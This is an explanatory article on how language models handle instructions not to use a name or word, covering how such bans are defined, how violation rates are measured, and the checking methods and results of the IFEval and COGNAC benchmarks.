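# When a language model is told not to use a name: why it still does, and how violations are detected

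## What it means to forbid a name

People sometimes tell a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, what to leave out of its text. A company may tell its support assistant never to name a competitor. A teacher may ask for a quiz question that does not contain its own answer. Researchers call such an instruction a negative lexical constraint, shortened here to "ban". Many bans concern a named entity, which is a particular person, place, organisation or work with a proper name, and models sometimes produce the name anyway. How often they do so depends on the model, the task, exactly what the ban covers and how the answer is checked. People who write bans rarely specify the last two.

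Suppose a reader asks a model to recommend George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* to a friend without using the title. The model writes, "If you read one dystopia this year, make it Orwell's 1984." Publishers have sold the book under both forms of the title, so the friend learns the title even though the characters "Nineteen Eighty-Four" don't appear in the sentence.

### String, entity and topic

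On a string reading, the ban covers only one sequence of characters. A program can determine whether the output breaks the ban by searching for that sequence, and the sentence about "1984" passes this test, called a string match.

On an entity reading, the ban covers the book under any name. "1984" is an alias, another string that refers to the same entity, so the same sentence fails. So would a sentence that used *The Last Man in Europe*, a title Orwell considered before publication. A checker therefore needs a list of aliases, and it is hard to know where the list should stop. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives a sentence that refers to one executive as "Victoria Chen", "CFO of Megabucks Banking", "her" and "the 38-year-old". Hardly anyone would say that "her" breaks a ban on Chen's name. The job title is a harder case, and so is "Orwell's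 last novel", which contains no title but identifies exactly one book.

A topic reading rules out any hint of the book. This recommendation would break it: "Try the novel about a clerk who rewrites old newspapers for a government that watches people through their televisions." Anyone who has read the book will recognise it, though the sentence passes on the entity reading because it contains neither the title nor an alias. A word list can't catch this kind of violation because the checker has to know the novel. Researchers therefore give such cases to a person or to an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether the output breaks the ban.

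The reader in the example cannot have meant the topic reading, because it is impossible to recommend a book without giving any hint of what it is. In other settings, the topic reading is the natural one. For example, a company that wants its chatbot to avoid discussing a lawsuit gains little if the chatbot describes the whole case and omits only the plaintiff's name.

### How a model produces text

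A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A name can take more than one token. The software that splits text for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cuts long numbers into three-digit chunks from the left, as *Tokenization counts* (2024) describes, so "1984" becomes "198" and "4". Qwen models use one token per digit, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Neither method gives the title "1984" a token of its own, and "198" also begins every other year of the 1980s.

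The probabilities come from raw scores called logits. If u(i) is the logit of token i, its probability is

P(i) = exp(u(i)) / [exp(u(1)) + exp(u(2)) + … + exp(u(V))],

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which gives probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%.

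There are several ways to pick a token from such a list. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, here "all", so it produces the same text every time for the same input. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time. Chatbots mostly use some form of sampling because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. A setting called temperature, which divides every logit before the probabilities are calculated, controls how close sampling is to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 59%, and at 0.1 it rises to 95%.

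A language model learns during training to follow instructions in its context. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then train it further on many instructions paired with suitable responses, a stage called instruction tuning. In later stages, they reward responses that people prefer and correct answers to reasoning problems. After this training, the model usually assigns a higher probability to text that follows an instruction than to text that ignores it.

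When a company deploys the model, it normally writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that software silently places before whatever the user types. The one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long. Whether a ban is in the system prompt or the user's message, the model therefore receives it as text on which the next token depends.

An ordinary prompt changes the probabilities of tokens but can't rule any of them out, because the exponential of any finite number is greater than zero. Suppose an instruction lowered the logit of "all" from 1.2 to −3 in the textbook example. Its probability would fall from 44% to about 1%, but a long answer has many points where the word could appear. If a banned word had a 1% chance of appearing at each of 50 points in a text, and the chances were independent, it would appear at least once in about 40% of texts.

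The problem remains under greedy decoding. If the instruction lowered the logit of "all" only from 1.2 to 1.0, "all" would still be the most likely word, so greedy decoding would produce it every time, while sampling would produce it about four times in ten.

To rule a token out completely, software has to intervene after the model has computed its scores, for instance by setting the token's logit to minus infinity. Engineers call this constrained decoding. It works on tokens, so it has the same difficulty with "1984". Blocking "198" everywhere would also prevent the model from writing 1985 in the usual way. The software would have to block "4" only after "198", and that would still block the year 1984 as well as the novel's title.

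### Violation rates and base rates

The usual measure of failure is the violation rate, the share of outputs that break the ban according to some stated check. Judging whether the instruction had any effect also requires the base rate, the share of outputs that would have contained the banned item without the ban.

Suppose two models are asked to recommend Orwell's novel. Without a ban on the title, model A uses it in 30% of its answers and model B in 10%. With the ban, both use it in 10%. Someone who reported only the violation rates would call the models equally obedient, but the ban removed two thirds of A's uses of the title and none of B's. If a third model went from 2% to 10%, the ban would have made it use the title more often. This is a real possibility because the instruction itself contains the title.

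A publisher running a guessing game only needs to know what share of answers give the title away, for example 10%. Someone who wants to know whether telling the model not to use the name helps also needs the share when the model isn't told.

Measured base rates, or how often models use a word without a ban, can be very high. In the game *Taboo*, players describe a word without using a list of related words. *Don't Say It!* (2026) found that models avoided the listed words in only 24.7% to 34.0% of descriptions when they had not been told to avoid them. Base rates can also be close to zero. A model is unlikely to mention *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in a conversation about bread, so a ban on the title would look effective there even if it had no effect.

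Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) filtered out instructions that models often satisfy without seeing them when they built *SEQUOR*, a benchmark that tests how well models follow instructions over long conversations. They took instructions from real conversations, had four small models answer 100 tasks without seeing the instruction, and asked three LLM judges whether the answers satisfied it anyway. They kept an instruction only if every judge found that at least 70% of the answers did not satisfy it. Most bans on a specific title would fail that filter on everyday tasks, because the answers would rarely mention the title anyway. A useful test of such a ban therefore needs questions to which the title is a likely answer.

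*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) computes the probability of the banned word with and without the instruction, instead of counting how often the word appears.

### When the check is wrong

Every violation rate depends partly on the check that produced it. The check can flag an output that respects the ban (a false positive) or miss one that breaks it (a false negative).

False positives and false negatives both depend on what the ban covers. If it covers only the string "Nineteen Eighty-Four", a correct search for that string makes no errors, by definition. If it covers the book, the same search has a false negative whenever the model writes "1984". Adding "1984" to the search fixes this but creates false positives, because the number is also a year. The search would flag a sentence about the launch of the Apple Macintosh in January 1984, for example. This will seldom matter in an answer about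 Orwell, but it might matter a great deal in a filter that runs over every conversation a company's chatbot has.

LLM judges can read context, but they also make mistakes, more often by rejecting answers that follow an instruction than by accepting answers that break it. Canaverde and colleagues paired 500 instructions with 500 tasks and had two commercial models write one answer meant to follow each instruction and one meant to break it. They then gave the answers to four candidate judges. GPT-oss-120B, the judge they went on to use, wrongly rejected 11.5% of the answers that followed the instruction and wrongly accepted 0.7% of those that broke it. The other three wrongly rejected between 8.9% and 15.1% and wrongly accepted less than 2%.

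Such a judge would give a model that never broke the instruction a violation rate of about 11.5%. If 20 of 1,000 answers broke the instruction, the judge would flag almost all of those 20 and about 113 others, so only about one flag in seven would be correct.

These results may not carry over to forbidden names, because the instructions concerned style, format, language and length, and whether a name occurs is probably easier to judge than whether a reply is snarky. Canaverde and colleagues also inspected only a subset of the answers by hand, so some of the apparent false positives may be answers in which the commercial model didn't follow the instructions.

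### How common bans are

The best evidence on how often people write bans comes from *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026), a study of prompts that programmers had built into their code. The researchers searched public code on GitHub for Python files that use either of two popular tools for sending text to a language model. Programmers often assemble a prompt from pieces scattered across a project, so the researchers wrote software that traced each piece to its source and put the text together. After they discarded fragments and duplicates, 57,640 prompts remained. A language model then split each prompt into separate instructions, an average of about seven per prompt, and labelled each one.

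Roughly 31% of the prompts contain at least one negative instruction, which tells the model what not to do. Negative instructions make up only 7% of all the instructions programmers wrote. Most are general guardrails against long answers or unwanted extra text.

Some prompts contain bans in the narrower sense. One asks for output in JSON, a common data format, and adds "don't use the word json". This is a string ban, and it is awkward because the model must produce JSON without naming it. Another prompt has the model play a character called Sophia "without ever hinting that you are an AI". This is a topic ban, which no list of forbidden words would be enough to enforce.

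The labels are fairly accurate. One expert checked 728 instructions from 100 randomly chosen prompts and agreed with the model on whether the instruction was negative for 98.63% of them. Six of the ten errors were false positives, which were restrictions that contain no negation, such as "Your answer must be within the scope of the information provided". The other four were negations that the labelling model missed.

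The high percentage makes the labeller look somewhat better than it is. Only 7% of the instructions are negative, so a labeller that never marked anything as negative would score about 93%. If the checked sample had the same share, it held around 50 negative instructions, and four misses would be about 8% of them. The labeller is still accurate enough to support a figure of "roughly 31%".

The sample is a bigger limitation because it leaves out private company code, other programming languages and everything people type into a chat window.

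*From Prompts to Templates* (2025) reports a similar result from a smaller set of 2,163 prompt templates from real applications. Nearly half of the constraints in these templates are "exclusion" constraints, which tell the model what to avoid. They fall into five groups, including instructions not to make up answers, not to repeat information and not to use certain technical features.

None of the five groups is about names. *Prompts in the Wild* lists 42 kinds of instruction, but none covers forbidden words or names, so prompts that ban a name make up an unknown share of the 31%.

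## Checking for forbidden words by program: IFEval

The easiest way to measure how often a model breaks a ban is to have a program search its answers for the forbidden words. The benchmark IFEval (Instruction-Following Eval) works this way. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 541 prompts, each containing at least one instruction that a short program can check. The instructions come in 25 kinds, such as writing at least a certain number of words, using no commas or answering only in a certain language. In one kind, "Forbidden Words", the model must leave certain words out.

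Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted a test that gives the same result every time. Human raters are slow and expensive, and they may disagree about instructions such as "write with a funny tone". Canaverde and colleagues found that LLM judges also make mistakes. String matching avoids these problems, but it can only test bans on specific strings.

### The prompts and their bans

Zhou and colleagues built their prompts by adding one to three randomly chosen instructions to each simple task. Instructions combined this way can contradict each other, such as a request for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. They therefore gave a language model a few worked examples and used it to find illogical prompts, which they removed. They also used a model, again with a few examples, to reword the remaining prompts, so that a high score would not just reflect familiarity with one phrasing.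 Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

The paper prints all 541 prompts, and 50 of them ban one or more words. Most of these words are ordinary ones, such as "university" in an itinerary for students visiting a campus. Only four prompts ban names or parts of names:

- A request to recommend a college rules out "DuPage" and "Dade", which are parts of the names of two American colleges.
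- A request for places to visit in Bohemia rules out "Moser", "Pravcice", "Karlovy" and "Vary", among other words.
- A request to summarise the Wikipedia article on the video game *Dota 2* rules out "icefrog" and "blizzard", a game developer's pseudonym and a games company.
- A request for a song criticising Taylor Swift's "We Are Never Ever Getting Back Together" rules out "Taylor", "Swift" and "Together".

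None of the prompts bans a complete title.

A model's overall IFEval score is therefore a poor measure of how it handles names. A model that broke all 50 bans and followed every other instruction would still get 491 of the 541 prompts right, or 90.8%. One that broke only the four bans on names would score 99.3%.

The base rates also vary widely between prompts. One prompt asks whether the Arctic is very cold for most of the year and forbids "yes" and "no". Another asks for general advice on starting a business and forbids "photography". Without the bans, a model would probably say "yes" in most answers to the Arctic question and rarely mention photography in the business advice. Zhou and colleagues report no results for the same prompts without the bans, so we can't tell from their scores how much difference the bans made.

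Two of the 50 prompts are impossible to follow, despite the filter and the manual check. One asks the model to rewrite "Them youngins be always on that damn phone" without "youngins" or "damn", but to begin by repeating the line that contains both words. The other forbids "economy", "demand" and "supply" but asks the model to repeat the entire request, which includes all three.

### Four scores

IFEval reports accuracy, the share of instructions or prompts that a model gets right, instead of a violation rate. Suppose a model follows two of the three instructions in one prompt and the only instruction in another. Its instruction-level accuracy is 75%, because it followed three of the four instructions. Its prompt-level accuracy is 50%, because it followed every instruction in only one of the two prompts.

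Each of these figures has a strict and a loose version. The strict version checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Zhou and colleagues added the loose version because trivial formatting can make a good answer fail. Their example is an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence after "P.S." in bold, it adds asterisks, and a simple search no longer finds the required string.

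The loose version deletes the asterisks, the first line and the last line of the answer, alone or in any combination, which gives eight versions including the original. Deleting the first and last lines removes remarks such as "Sure, here it is:" and "Hope it helps." The model gets credit for an instruction if any of the eight versions passes.

In November 2023, GPT-4 had a strict prompt-level accuracy of 76.89% (416 of 541 prompts). The loose version counted 13 more prompts as correct, raising this to 79.30%. GPT-4's instruction-level accuracy was 83.57% strict and 85.37% loose. PaLM 2 S, a small Google model tested that August, had a strict prompt-level accuracy of 43.07%. These results are three years old, so they are weak evidence about current models. They also combine all 25 kinds of instruction, so GPT-4's 23% failure rate doesn't measure how often it violates bans.

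### How the program looks for a word

The test data list the forbidden words for each prompt with a ban. Google Research's published scoring code rejects an empty answer, even though it contains no forbidden words. It searches any other answer for the words on the list.

Tests that Google Research published with the code show that this search ignores capitals and matches only whole words. In one test, the forbidden words are "HOUSE", "POWER" and "BECOME". The passage has to fail, although it contains "power" and "become" only in lower case and doesn't contain "house", so a passage can fail without containing every word on the list. In another test, the forbidden words are "GENE" and "TRANSFORM", and a passage containing "Generative Pre-trained Transformer" has to pass.

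One IFEval prompt asks for rock lyrics entirely in capital letters and forbids the word "rock", so the search has to ignore capitalization or it would miss "ROCK". It also has to match only whole words, or it would find the carmaker Ford in "afford" and Apple in "pineapple".

Other versions of the code may follow different rules. Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests, includes a version of *IFEval* that runs a fork (a separately maintained copy) of the official code. *MathIF* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that adds instructions to maths problems, reuses some of IFEval's code. Its check for required words ignores capitalisation but accepts parts of words, so "pineapple" would count as a mention of "apple". Anyone who reports a violation rate from a string match should therefore state which version of the code they used.

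IFEval is written in Python, where programmers usually match a whole word by putting `\b` on both sides of it. `\b` matches a word boundary, a place where a word character is next to a non-word character or to the start or end of the text. Word characters are letters, digits and the underscore, so spaces, apostrophes, hyphens and asterisks are non-word characters.

Under this definition, a search for "Taylor" and "Swift" as whole words misses the hashtag "#TaylorSwift", because there is no boundary between the two names. It also misses names joined by underscores, as in "taylor_swift".

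Names that end in punctuation cause a bigger problem. In "Yahoo! Mail", the exclamation mark and the space after it are both non-word characters, so there is no word boundary between them. A search for "Yahoo!" with a word-boundary marker on each side therefore finds nothing, and a company using it to check for a competitor's banned brand name would record a violation rate of zero. Searching for "Yahoo" without the exclamation mark solves the problem.

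IFEval also doesn't measure whether the answer is good. A model that replied "I can't help with that" to every request would pass nearly every ban in the benchmark. It would lose marks only on prompts that also contained an instruction this reply doesn't satisfy, such as a minimum length.

### The check applied to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*

The table shows what a search for whole words, written in the usual way, would find in ten mentions of Orwell's novel.

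| What the model writes | Match for "Nineteen Eighty-Four"? | Match for "1984"? |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | No | Yes |
| 1984's | No | Yes |
| NINETEEN EIGHTY-FOUR | Yes | No |
| Nineteen Eighty-Four's | Yes | No |
| Nineteen Eighty Four, with a space for the hyphen | No | No |
| Nineteen Eighty–Four, with a dash for the hyphen | No | No |
| The full title between asterisks | Yes | No |
| The title with asterisks around "Nineteen" only | No | No |
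| The full title between underscores | No | No |
| Neunzehnhundertvierundachtzig, the title in German | No | No |

A search for both strings still misses five of the ten mentions. Some of these misses are hard to notice because the reader usually sees formatted text, where asterisks and underscores have become bold or italic type. A non-breaking hyphen, which prevents a line break, also looks exactly like an ordinary hyphen, but a program treats it as a different character.

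Four of the five missed mentions are easy to catch. Before searching, the program can delete formatting marks and replace every hyphen and dash with a space, in both the answer and the forbidden title. It would still miss the German title unless someone had put it on the list.

The Bohemia prompt in IFEval has the same weakness. It forbids "Karlovy" and "Vary", the two words in a spa town's name, but a model can write "Carlsbad", the town's traditional English name. It also forbids "Pravcice", but a model that used the Czech spelling, "Pravčice", would pass because the check ignores differences in capitalization but not accents.

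### Titles that are common words

Ignoring capitals causes false matches when a title is also an everyday word. Stephen King's novel *It* and Spike Jonze's film *Her* are extreme cases. If one word in every hundred is "it", and the words are independent, a string match for the novel's title would flag about 87% of 200-word answers, whether or not they had anything to do with King. One IFEval prompt asks for an essay about the film version of *It* but doesn't forbid the title.

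A case-sensitive check would help only partly, because "It" and "Her" often begin sentences. It would also miss the title in a text written entirely in capitals or lower case. A program could instead look for the word in italics or quotation marks, but it would miss every title the model left unmarked.

Jane Austen's *Emma* poses a different problem. The word "Emma" is nearly always a name, but it names both the book and its heroine. If a teacher forbids the title in a quiz question, any mention of "Emma" reveals the answer, so a string match correctly flags it. If a publisher instead wants a summary that may discuss the characters but not repeat the title, the match produces a false positive whenever the summary names the heroine. No rule about capitals can separate the two uses, so a person or an LLM judge has to read the sentence.

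Three of IFEval's four bans on names include ordinary words. An itinerary for Bohemia that says "prices vary by season" fails the check for "Vary", a summary of *Dota 2* that mentions "a blizzard of spells" fails the check for "blizzard", and a song with the line "a swift goodbye" fails the check for "Swift". These are violations if the bans cover the words themselves, but false positives if the bans are meant to cover only the town, the company and the singer.

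Anyone planning to use a string match can estimate in advance how often it will produce false positives by running it on a few hundred answers to questions unrelated to the forbidden name. Almost every match in those answers will be a false positive.

### What the loose score excuses

The loose score has a flaw that matters more for bans than for most other instructions. Suppose a prompt forbids the title "Nineteen Eighty-Four", and the model answers in two paragraphs:

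> You should read Nineteen Eighty-Four.
>
> It is short, frightening and very hard to put down.

The strict check finds the title, and the answer fails. The loose check also tests the answer without its first line. The remaining text doesn't contain the title, so the answer passes, although the reader sees the title in the first sentence.

The code splits an answer at line breaks, so a "line" is often a whole paragraph. In a four-paragraph answer, the loose score misses a title in the first paragraph, the last or both, because one of the eight versions leaves out both. If a title appears once and is equally likely to be in any paragraph, the loose score misses it half the time in a four-paragraph answer, two thirds of the time in a three-paragraph answer and always in a two-paragraph answer. It never misses a title this way in a single-paragraph answer, because deleting the only line leaves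 nothing and the code doesn't accept an empty version. For book recommendations, the real share of missed titles may be higher, since people usually name a book at the start.

Deleting the asterisks doesn't help the loose check find forbidden titles. If the model puts only "Nineteen" in bold, the version without asterisks contains the full title and fails, but the original still passes, and the loose check requires only one version to pass. An answer that passes the strict check therefore always passes the loose one.

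Zhou and colleagues warn of a similar problem with length, where an answer that breaks a word limit can pass once its first line is removed. They call this a false positive because their program checks whether the model followed instructions, but it is a false negative for someone looking for violations. They recommend using the loose score only as a complement to the strict one, and a comment in Google Research's code calls the loose score an upper bound.

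The loose check is sometimes right to delete a line. One prompt requires a JSON-formatted post about a flea market but forbids the words "flea" and "JSON". This resembles the ban that Basmov and colleagues found in real software. Models often put JSON in a code block that begins with the label "json". The strict check would count this label as a violation, but the loose check can ignore it because it is on the first line.

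Under the loose score, an answer can also pass the two impossible prompts, because the code checks the eight versions of the answer separately for each instruction. An answer that repeats the request on its first line can get credit for the repetition in a version that keeps that line, and for leaving out the forbidden words in a version that drops it.

A better test for a banned name would remove formatting marks and code labels, then apply the strict check to everything the reader sees. This would fix the problem with the JSON label while still catching a title in the opening sentence.

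### Checks in other languages

Whole-word matching suits English better than many other languages. IFEval has three bans on German or French words. In one prompt, the model must translate a sentence about a friend who was "not very smart" into German without using "schlau", a German word for "smart". The translation "nicht sehr schlau" fails, but "nicht der Schlauste" ("not the smartest") passes because the added ending keeps "schlau" from matching as a whole word.

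In some languages, names take endings too. The Russian form of "Orwell" is "Оруэлл", but "a novel by Orwell" is "роман Оруэлла". A whole-word search for "Оруэлл" misses "Оруэлла". To catch it, the checker needs a list of all the forms or has to reduce words to their stems before comparing them. Turkish is easier because it puts an apostrophe between a name and its ending. The apostrophe creates a word boundary, so a whole-word search finds "Orwell" in "Orwell'in" ("Orwell's"), just as it finds "1984" in "1984's".

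Chinese has no spaces between words, and Python treats Chinese characters as word characters. A whole-word search for 奥威尔 ("Orwell") therefore doesn't find the name in "我喜欢奥威尔的小说" ("I like Orwell's novels"), where it has other Chinese characters on both sides. Such a check would make a model look almost perfectly obedient in Chinese. It would work better for book titles, which Chinese writers normally put between 《 and 》, because these marks are not word characters and so create the boundaries the search needs.

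Searching for the characters without requiring boundaries would find Orwell's name in the example, but it can also find names that aren't there. The Chinese name of Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, is 马云. The same two characters appear together in "人马云集" ("people have gathered in large numbers"), where 马 ends one word and 云 begins the next. Software that divides Chinese text into words can prevent such errors, but it may divide an unfamiliar name in the wrong place.

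### Familiar instructions and new ones

IFEval's prompts and code have been public since 2023, so developers can train their models on the same 25 kinds of instruction. A high score may therefore show only that a model has learned these kinds, not that it follows precise instructions in general.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models strongly overfitted to the small set of checkable instructions in existing benchmarks, doing much better on those than on new ones. Even the strongest models of the time struggled to follow exact instructions about their output.

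The researchers' own benchmark, IFBench, has 58 other kinds of instruction, including a category about the use of words. In an example from the documentation of EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, the model has to use "kaleidoscope" once, "nebula" twice, "whisper" three times, "labyrinth" five times and "paradox" seven times. Formally, a ban is the same kind of instruction with a count of zero. A ban should be easier to follow in one respect, because the model doesn't have to keep track of how often it has used the word.

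*MathIF* also shows that checkable instructions can be hard to follow in an unfamiliar setting. The benchmark combines 420 maths problems with one, two or three instructions about length, wording or format. Qwen3-14B, the best model on its leaderboard, followed all the instructions in 50.71% of cases. The larger Qwen3-32B did so in only 43.81%, although it solved more of the problems correctly. These are open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, far behind the best ones of late 2026, and the totals don't show how many of the failures involved instructions about wording.

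The overfitting that Pyatkin and colleagues found concerns checkable instructions in general. If it extends to bans, a model may obey "Do not include the keywords", a common phrase in IFEval, more reliably than a teacher's request not to give away the title. A tester can check this by wording the same ban in several ways and comparing the violation rates.

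## Banning a whole class of names: the COGNAC benchmark

IFEval's bans list the words the model must leave out. People also ban whole classes of names, such as when a company tells its chatbot not to mention any competitor. Both the model and anyone checking its answer then have to work out which names the ban covers.

*Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced COGNAC, an early test of bans on a whole class of names. Each prompt contains a topic, three example sentences about members of that topic, and a ban. In one prompt, the model reads about three UK citizens and must continue the list without mentioning any politician. GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, continued with William Lamb, 2nd Viscount Melbourne, a nineteenth-century prime minister.

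Two of the three examples in that prompt were prime ministers too, which pointed the model towards the banned class. The Princeton University researchers also chose bans that a model was likely to break, by having GPT-2 XL, a smaller OpenAI model, continue each list and then banning a class that its continuation belonged to. The base rate should therefore be high, at least for GPT-2 XL. Like Zhou and colleagues, the researchers report no results for the same prompts without the bans.

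### Two sources of classes

Half of the benchmark uses WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. The topic is a broad class, such as motor vehicles, and the ban is a narrower class inside it, such as cars. This half has 3,073 pairs of topic and ban, drawn from animals, vehicles, art, food and sport. Most of the banned words are ordinary nouns.

The other half is about named people. It uses Wikidata, a database of facts that anyone can edit, and sorts people by five properties: occupation, citizenship, education, place of birth and place of death. In one prompt, the topic is journalists and the ban covers anyone born in Cambridge. There are 540 pairs of topic and ban. Chen and colleagues included only dead people, so that the facts would not change.

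### Checking an answer against a list

To check a ban on politicians, a program takes three steps:

1. It looks up the name of everyone in the Wikidata set whose occupation is "politician".
2. It searches the answer for each name by string match.
3. It records a violation if it finds at least one.

A similar search using a list of UK citizens determines whether the answer is on topic. The program doesn't need to determine whether somebody is a politician, but its accuracy is limited by its list.

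The most obvious gap is living people. Tony Blair was alive when Chen and colleagues built the benchmark, so a sentence about him would pass the check for politicians. A sentence about a dead politician would also pass if Wikidata leaves that person out or lists them only as a lawyer.

The search also misses people mentioned by other names. "Lord Melbourne" does not contain "William Lamb", and "Churchill" does not contain "Winston Churchill". COGNAC takes its example sentences from Wikipedia, whose articles usually open with a person's full name. One example begins with "Michael Mackintosh Foot", a former leader of the Labour Party, and the search misses him if the list has only "Michael Foot". A model that imitates the examples will also write names in full.

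Wikidata records aliases for many people, and adding them to the list would catch many of these cases. Surnames are harder to add because some, such as "Foot", "Heath" and "Brown", are also ordinary words.

The opposite error happens when a permitted name matches one on the list. Michael Collins was an Irish politician, but another Michael Collins flew to the Moon on Apollo 11. A search for "George Washington" also finds the scientist George Washington Carver. COGNAC contains a similar mix-up. One of its examples of a motor vehicle is a cruiser, described as a type of warship, probably because WordNet lists "cruiser" as a police car while Wikipedia's article of that name is about ships.

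Whether the program is wrong to flag a name sometimes depends on how the prompt words the ban. COGNAC has 35 instruction templates. One tells the model not to "include examples of" the banned class, and another tells it to omit "any mention of" the class. Suppose the banned class is politicians, and the model writes that Graham Sutherland was an English artist who painted Winston Churchill. The sentence obeys the first instruction, because Sutherland was not a politician, but breaks the second by mentioning Churchill. The program flags it in both cases.

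In the WordNet half, the program searches only for the lowest entries in the hierarchy, such as particular kinds of car. It doesn't search for the word "car" itself, so "A car is a road vehicle with four wheels" is not counted as violating a ban on cars.

### Why obedience alone is a poor score

A model can obey almost any ban by writing about something else. COGNAC's main score therefore counts an answer as correct only if it names at least one member of the topic and no member of the banned class. This rule also limits the errors caused by names missing from the lists. For example, a sentence about Tony Blair passes the ban because he is missing from the banned list, but it doesn't count as correct because he is also missing from the topic list of UK citizens.

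The table gives the results for 500 test prompts from WordNet and 198 from Wikidata. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. CognacGen is GPT-2 XL with the researchers' remedy applied.

| Model | WordNet: on topic | WordNet: broke ban | WordNet: main score | Wikidata: on topic | Wikidata: broke ban | Wikidata: main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 86.8% | 74.8% | 12.0% | 38.6% | 37.0% | 18.4% |
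| GPT-3 | 57.0% | 34.8% | 22.4% | 25.2% | 11.1% | 20.2% |
| CognacGen | 54.8% | 22.4% | 32.4% | 43.9% | 19.7% | 31.8% |
| InstructGPT | 82.6% | 33.6% | 49.0% | 52.5% | 16.7% | 41.9% |

On Wikidata, GPT-3 has the lowest violation rate of the four, mainly because it often went off topic. When the prompt asked for journalists not born in Cambridge, it wrote about Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, a labour activist born in New Hampshire. The answer didn't violate the ban, but Chen and colleagues cite it as a failure to stay on topic.

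InstructGPT broke the ban more often than GPT-3, in 16.7% of answers against 11.1%, but it stayed on topic about twice as often. It is fairer to compare only the on-topic answers, and about 20% of those broke the ban for each model. This figure comes from subtracting the main score in the table from the on-topic rate, which gives 5.0 out of 25.2 for GPT-3 and 10.6 out of 52.5 for InstructGPT. The samples are small, roughly 50 on-topic answers for GPT-3 and 104 for InstructGPT, but they show no sign that InstructGPT was worse at avoiding the banned names.

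On WordNet, GPT-3 and InstructGPT broke the ban almost equally often, in 34.8% and 33.6% of all answers. Among on-topic answers, however, GPT-3 broke it more often, about 61% of the time compared with about 41% for InstructGPT.

### Listing the banned names and blocking them

CognacGen makes the model write a list of banned names before it answers. If wine is banned, the software prompts the model with "What are some examples of wine?" and stores the reply. It builds a list for the topic the same way. While the model writes its answer, the software raises the scores of tokens from the topic list and lowers the scores of tokens from the banned list.

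If u(i) is the original logit of token i, the new one is

u′(i) = u(i) + α·t(i) − β·c(i).

Here t(i) is 1 if token i could come next in a name on the topic list and 0 otherwise, and c(i) is the same for the banned list. Chen and colleagues set α to 5 and β to 100. Adding 5 to a logit makes a token about 148 times as likely relative to tokens whose logits have not changed. Subtracting 100 divides its relative probability by more than 10^43, which in practice blocks it. *Don't Say It!* applies blocking during generation to newer models.

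Names that span several tokens make this harder. Suppose the model's list of wines is "merlot", "cabernet", "pinot noir" and "pinot gris", and each word is one token. If the software simply lowered the score of every token on the list at every step, the model could no longer write "film noir".

CognacGen avoids this with a trie, a tree in which each path from the root spells out one name. Here the root has three branches, "merlot", "cabernet" and "pinot", and "pinot" branches into "noir" and "gris". When no name is in progress, CognacGen lowers the probability of only the three tokens next to the root. It lowers the probability of "noir" and "gris" only after "pinot", so the model can still write "film noir".

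The tree matters even more for the topic list. Without it, the software would raise the probability of every first name and surname on the list at every step, and the model could easily combine one person's first name with another's surname, producing a name that matches nobody in the database.

This design still blocks more than it has to, because it makes the first token of every banned name less likely before the model has written the rest. A ban on pinot noir alone would also block pinot gris, and a list containing George Canning, another prime minister, would make it hard to begin a sentence with George Orwell. The software could instead lower the probability of only the token that completes a banned name, as it could block "4" only after "198". But the model might then start a banned name and have to finish it some other way.

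In the full version of CognacGen, the model also has to work out the topic and the ban from the prompt. Chen and colleagues trained a small set of extra parameters for this and left the original model unchanged. The main score on Wikidata varied with the prompt template, from 32.6% when the topic came before the examples and the ban after them, to 17.4% when both came before and 11.4% when both came after. The templates also differed in wording, so position may not explain the whole gap.

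### Missing names and failed avoidance

CognacGen could fail because the model's list is incomplete or because the software doesn't keep the listed names out. To tell these causes apart, Chen and colleagues replaced the model's lists with perfect ones from the database. They also ran both versions without the tree. All four runs used Wikidata, and the software received the topic and the ban directly.

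| List of names | Tree | On topic | Broke ban | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | Yes | 43.8% | 14.2% | 35.8% |
| Model's own | No | 11.2% | 3.2% | 10.4% |
| Database | Yes | 73.4% | 0.4% | 73.0% |
| Database | No | 12.6% | 2.0% | 13.2% |

The last row contains an error. Its main score is higher than its on-topic rate, but only on-topic answers count towards the main score. Either figure would still be far below the 73% that the same list achieved with the tree.

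With a perfect list and the tree, violations almost disappeared. Most of CognacGen's violations therefore came from names missing from its list, not from a failure to block the names on it. But the 0.4% figure understates violations because the same database supplied both the list and the check, so a living politician's name would be neither blocked nor counted.

Knowing the banned names accounts for only a small part of the improvement in the main score. Of the 37.2-percentage-point rise, 29.6 points came from answers being on topic more often and 7.6 from fewer violations among on-topic answers. GPT-2 XL had more trouble naming people who belonged to the topic than avoiding banned names. When the topic was a place of birth, CognacGen never named anyone who belonged to it.

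The size of the banned class probably also matters. CognacGen broke 37.4% of bans on naming people with a certain citizenship but only 3.6% of bans on naming people who died in a certain place. The model writes 200 tokens for its list, enough for a few dozen names, a tiny fraction of a country's citizens. The base rates may also differ, since any one place of death covers fewer people.

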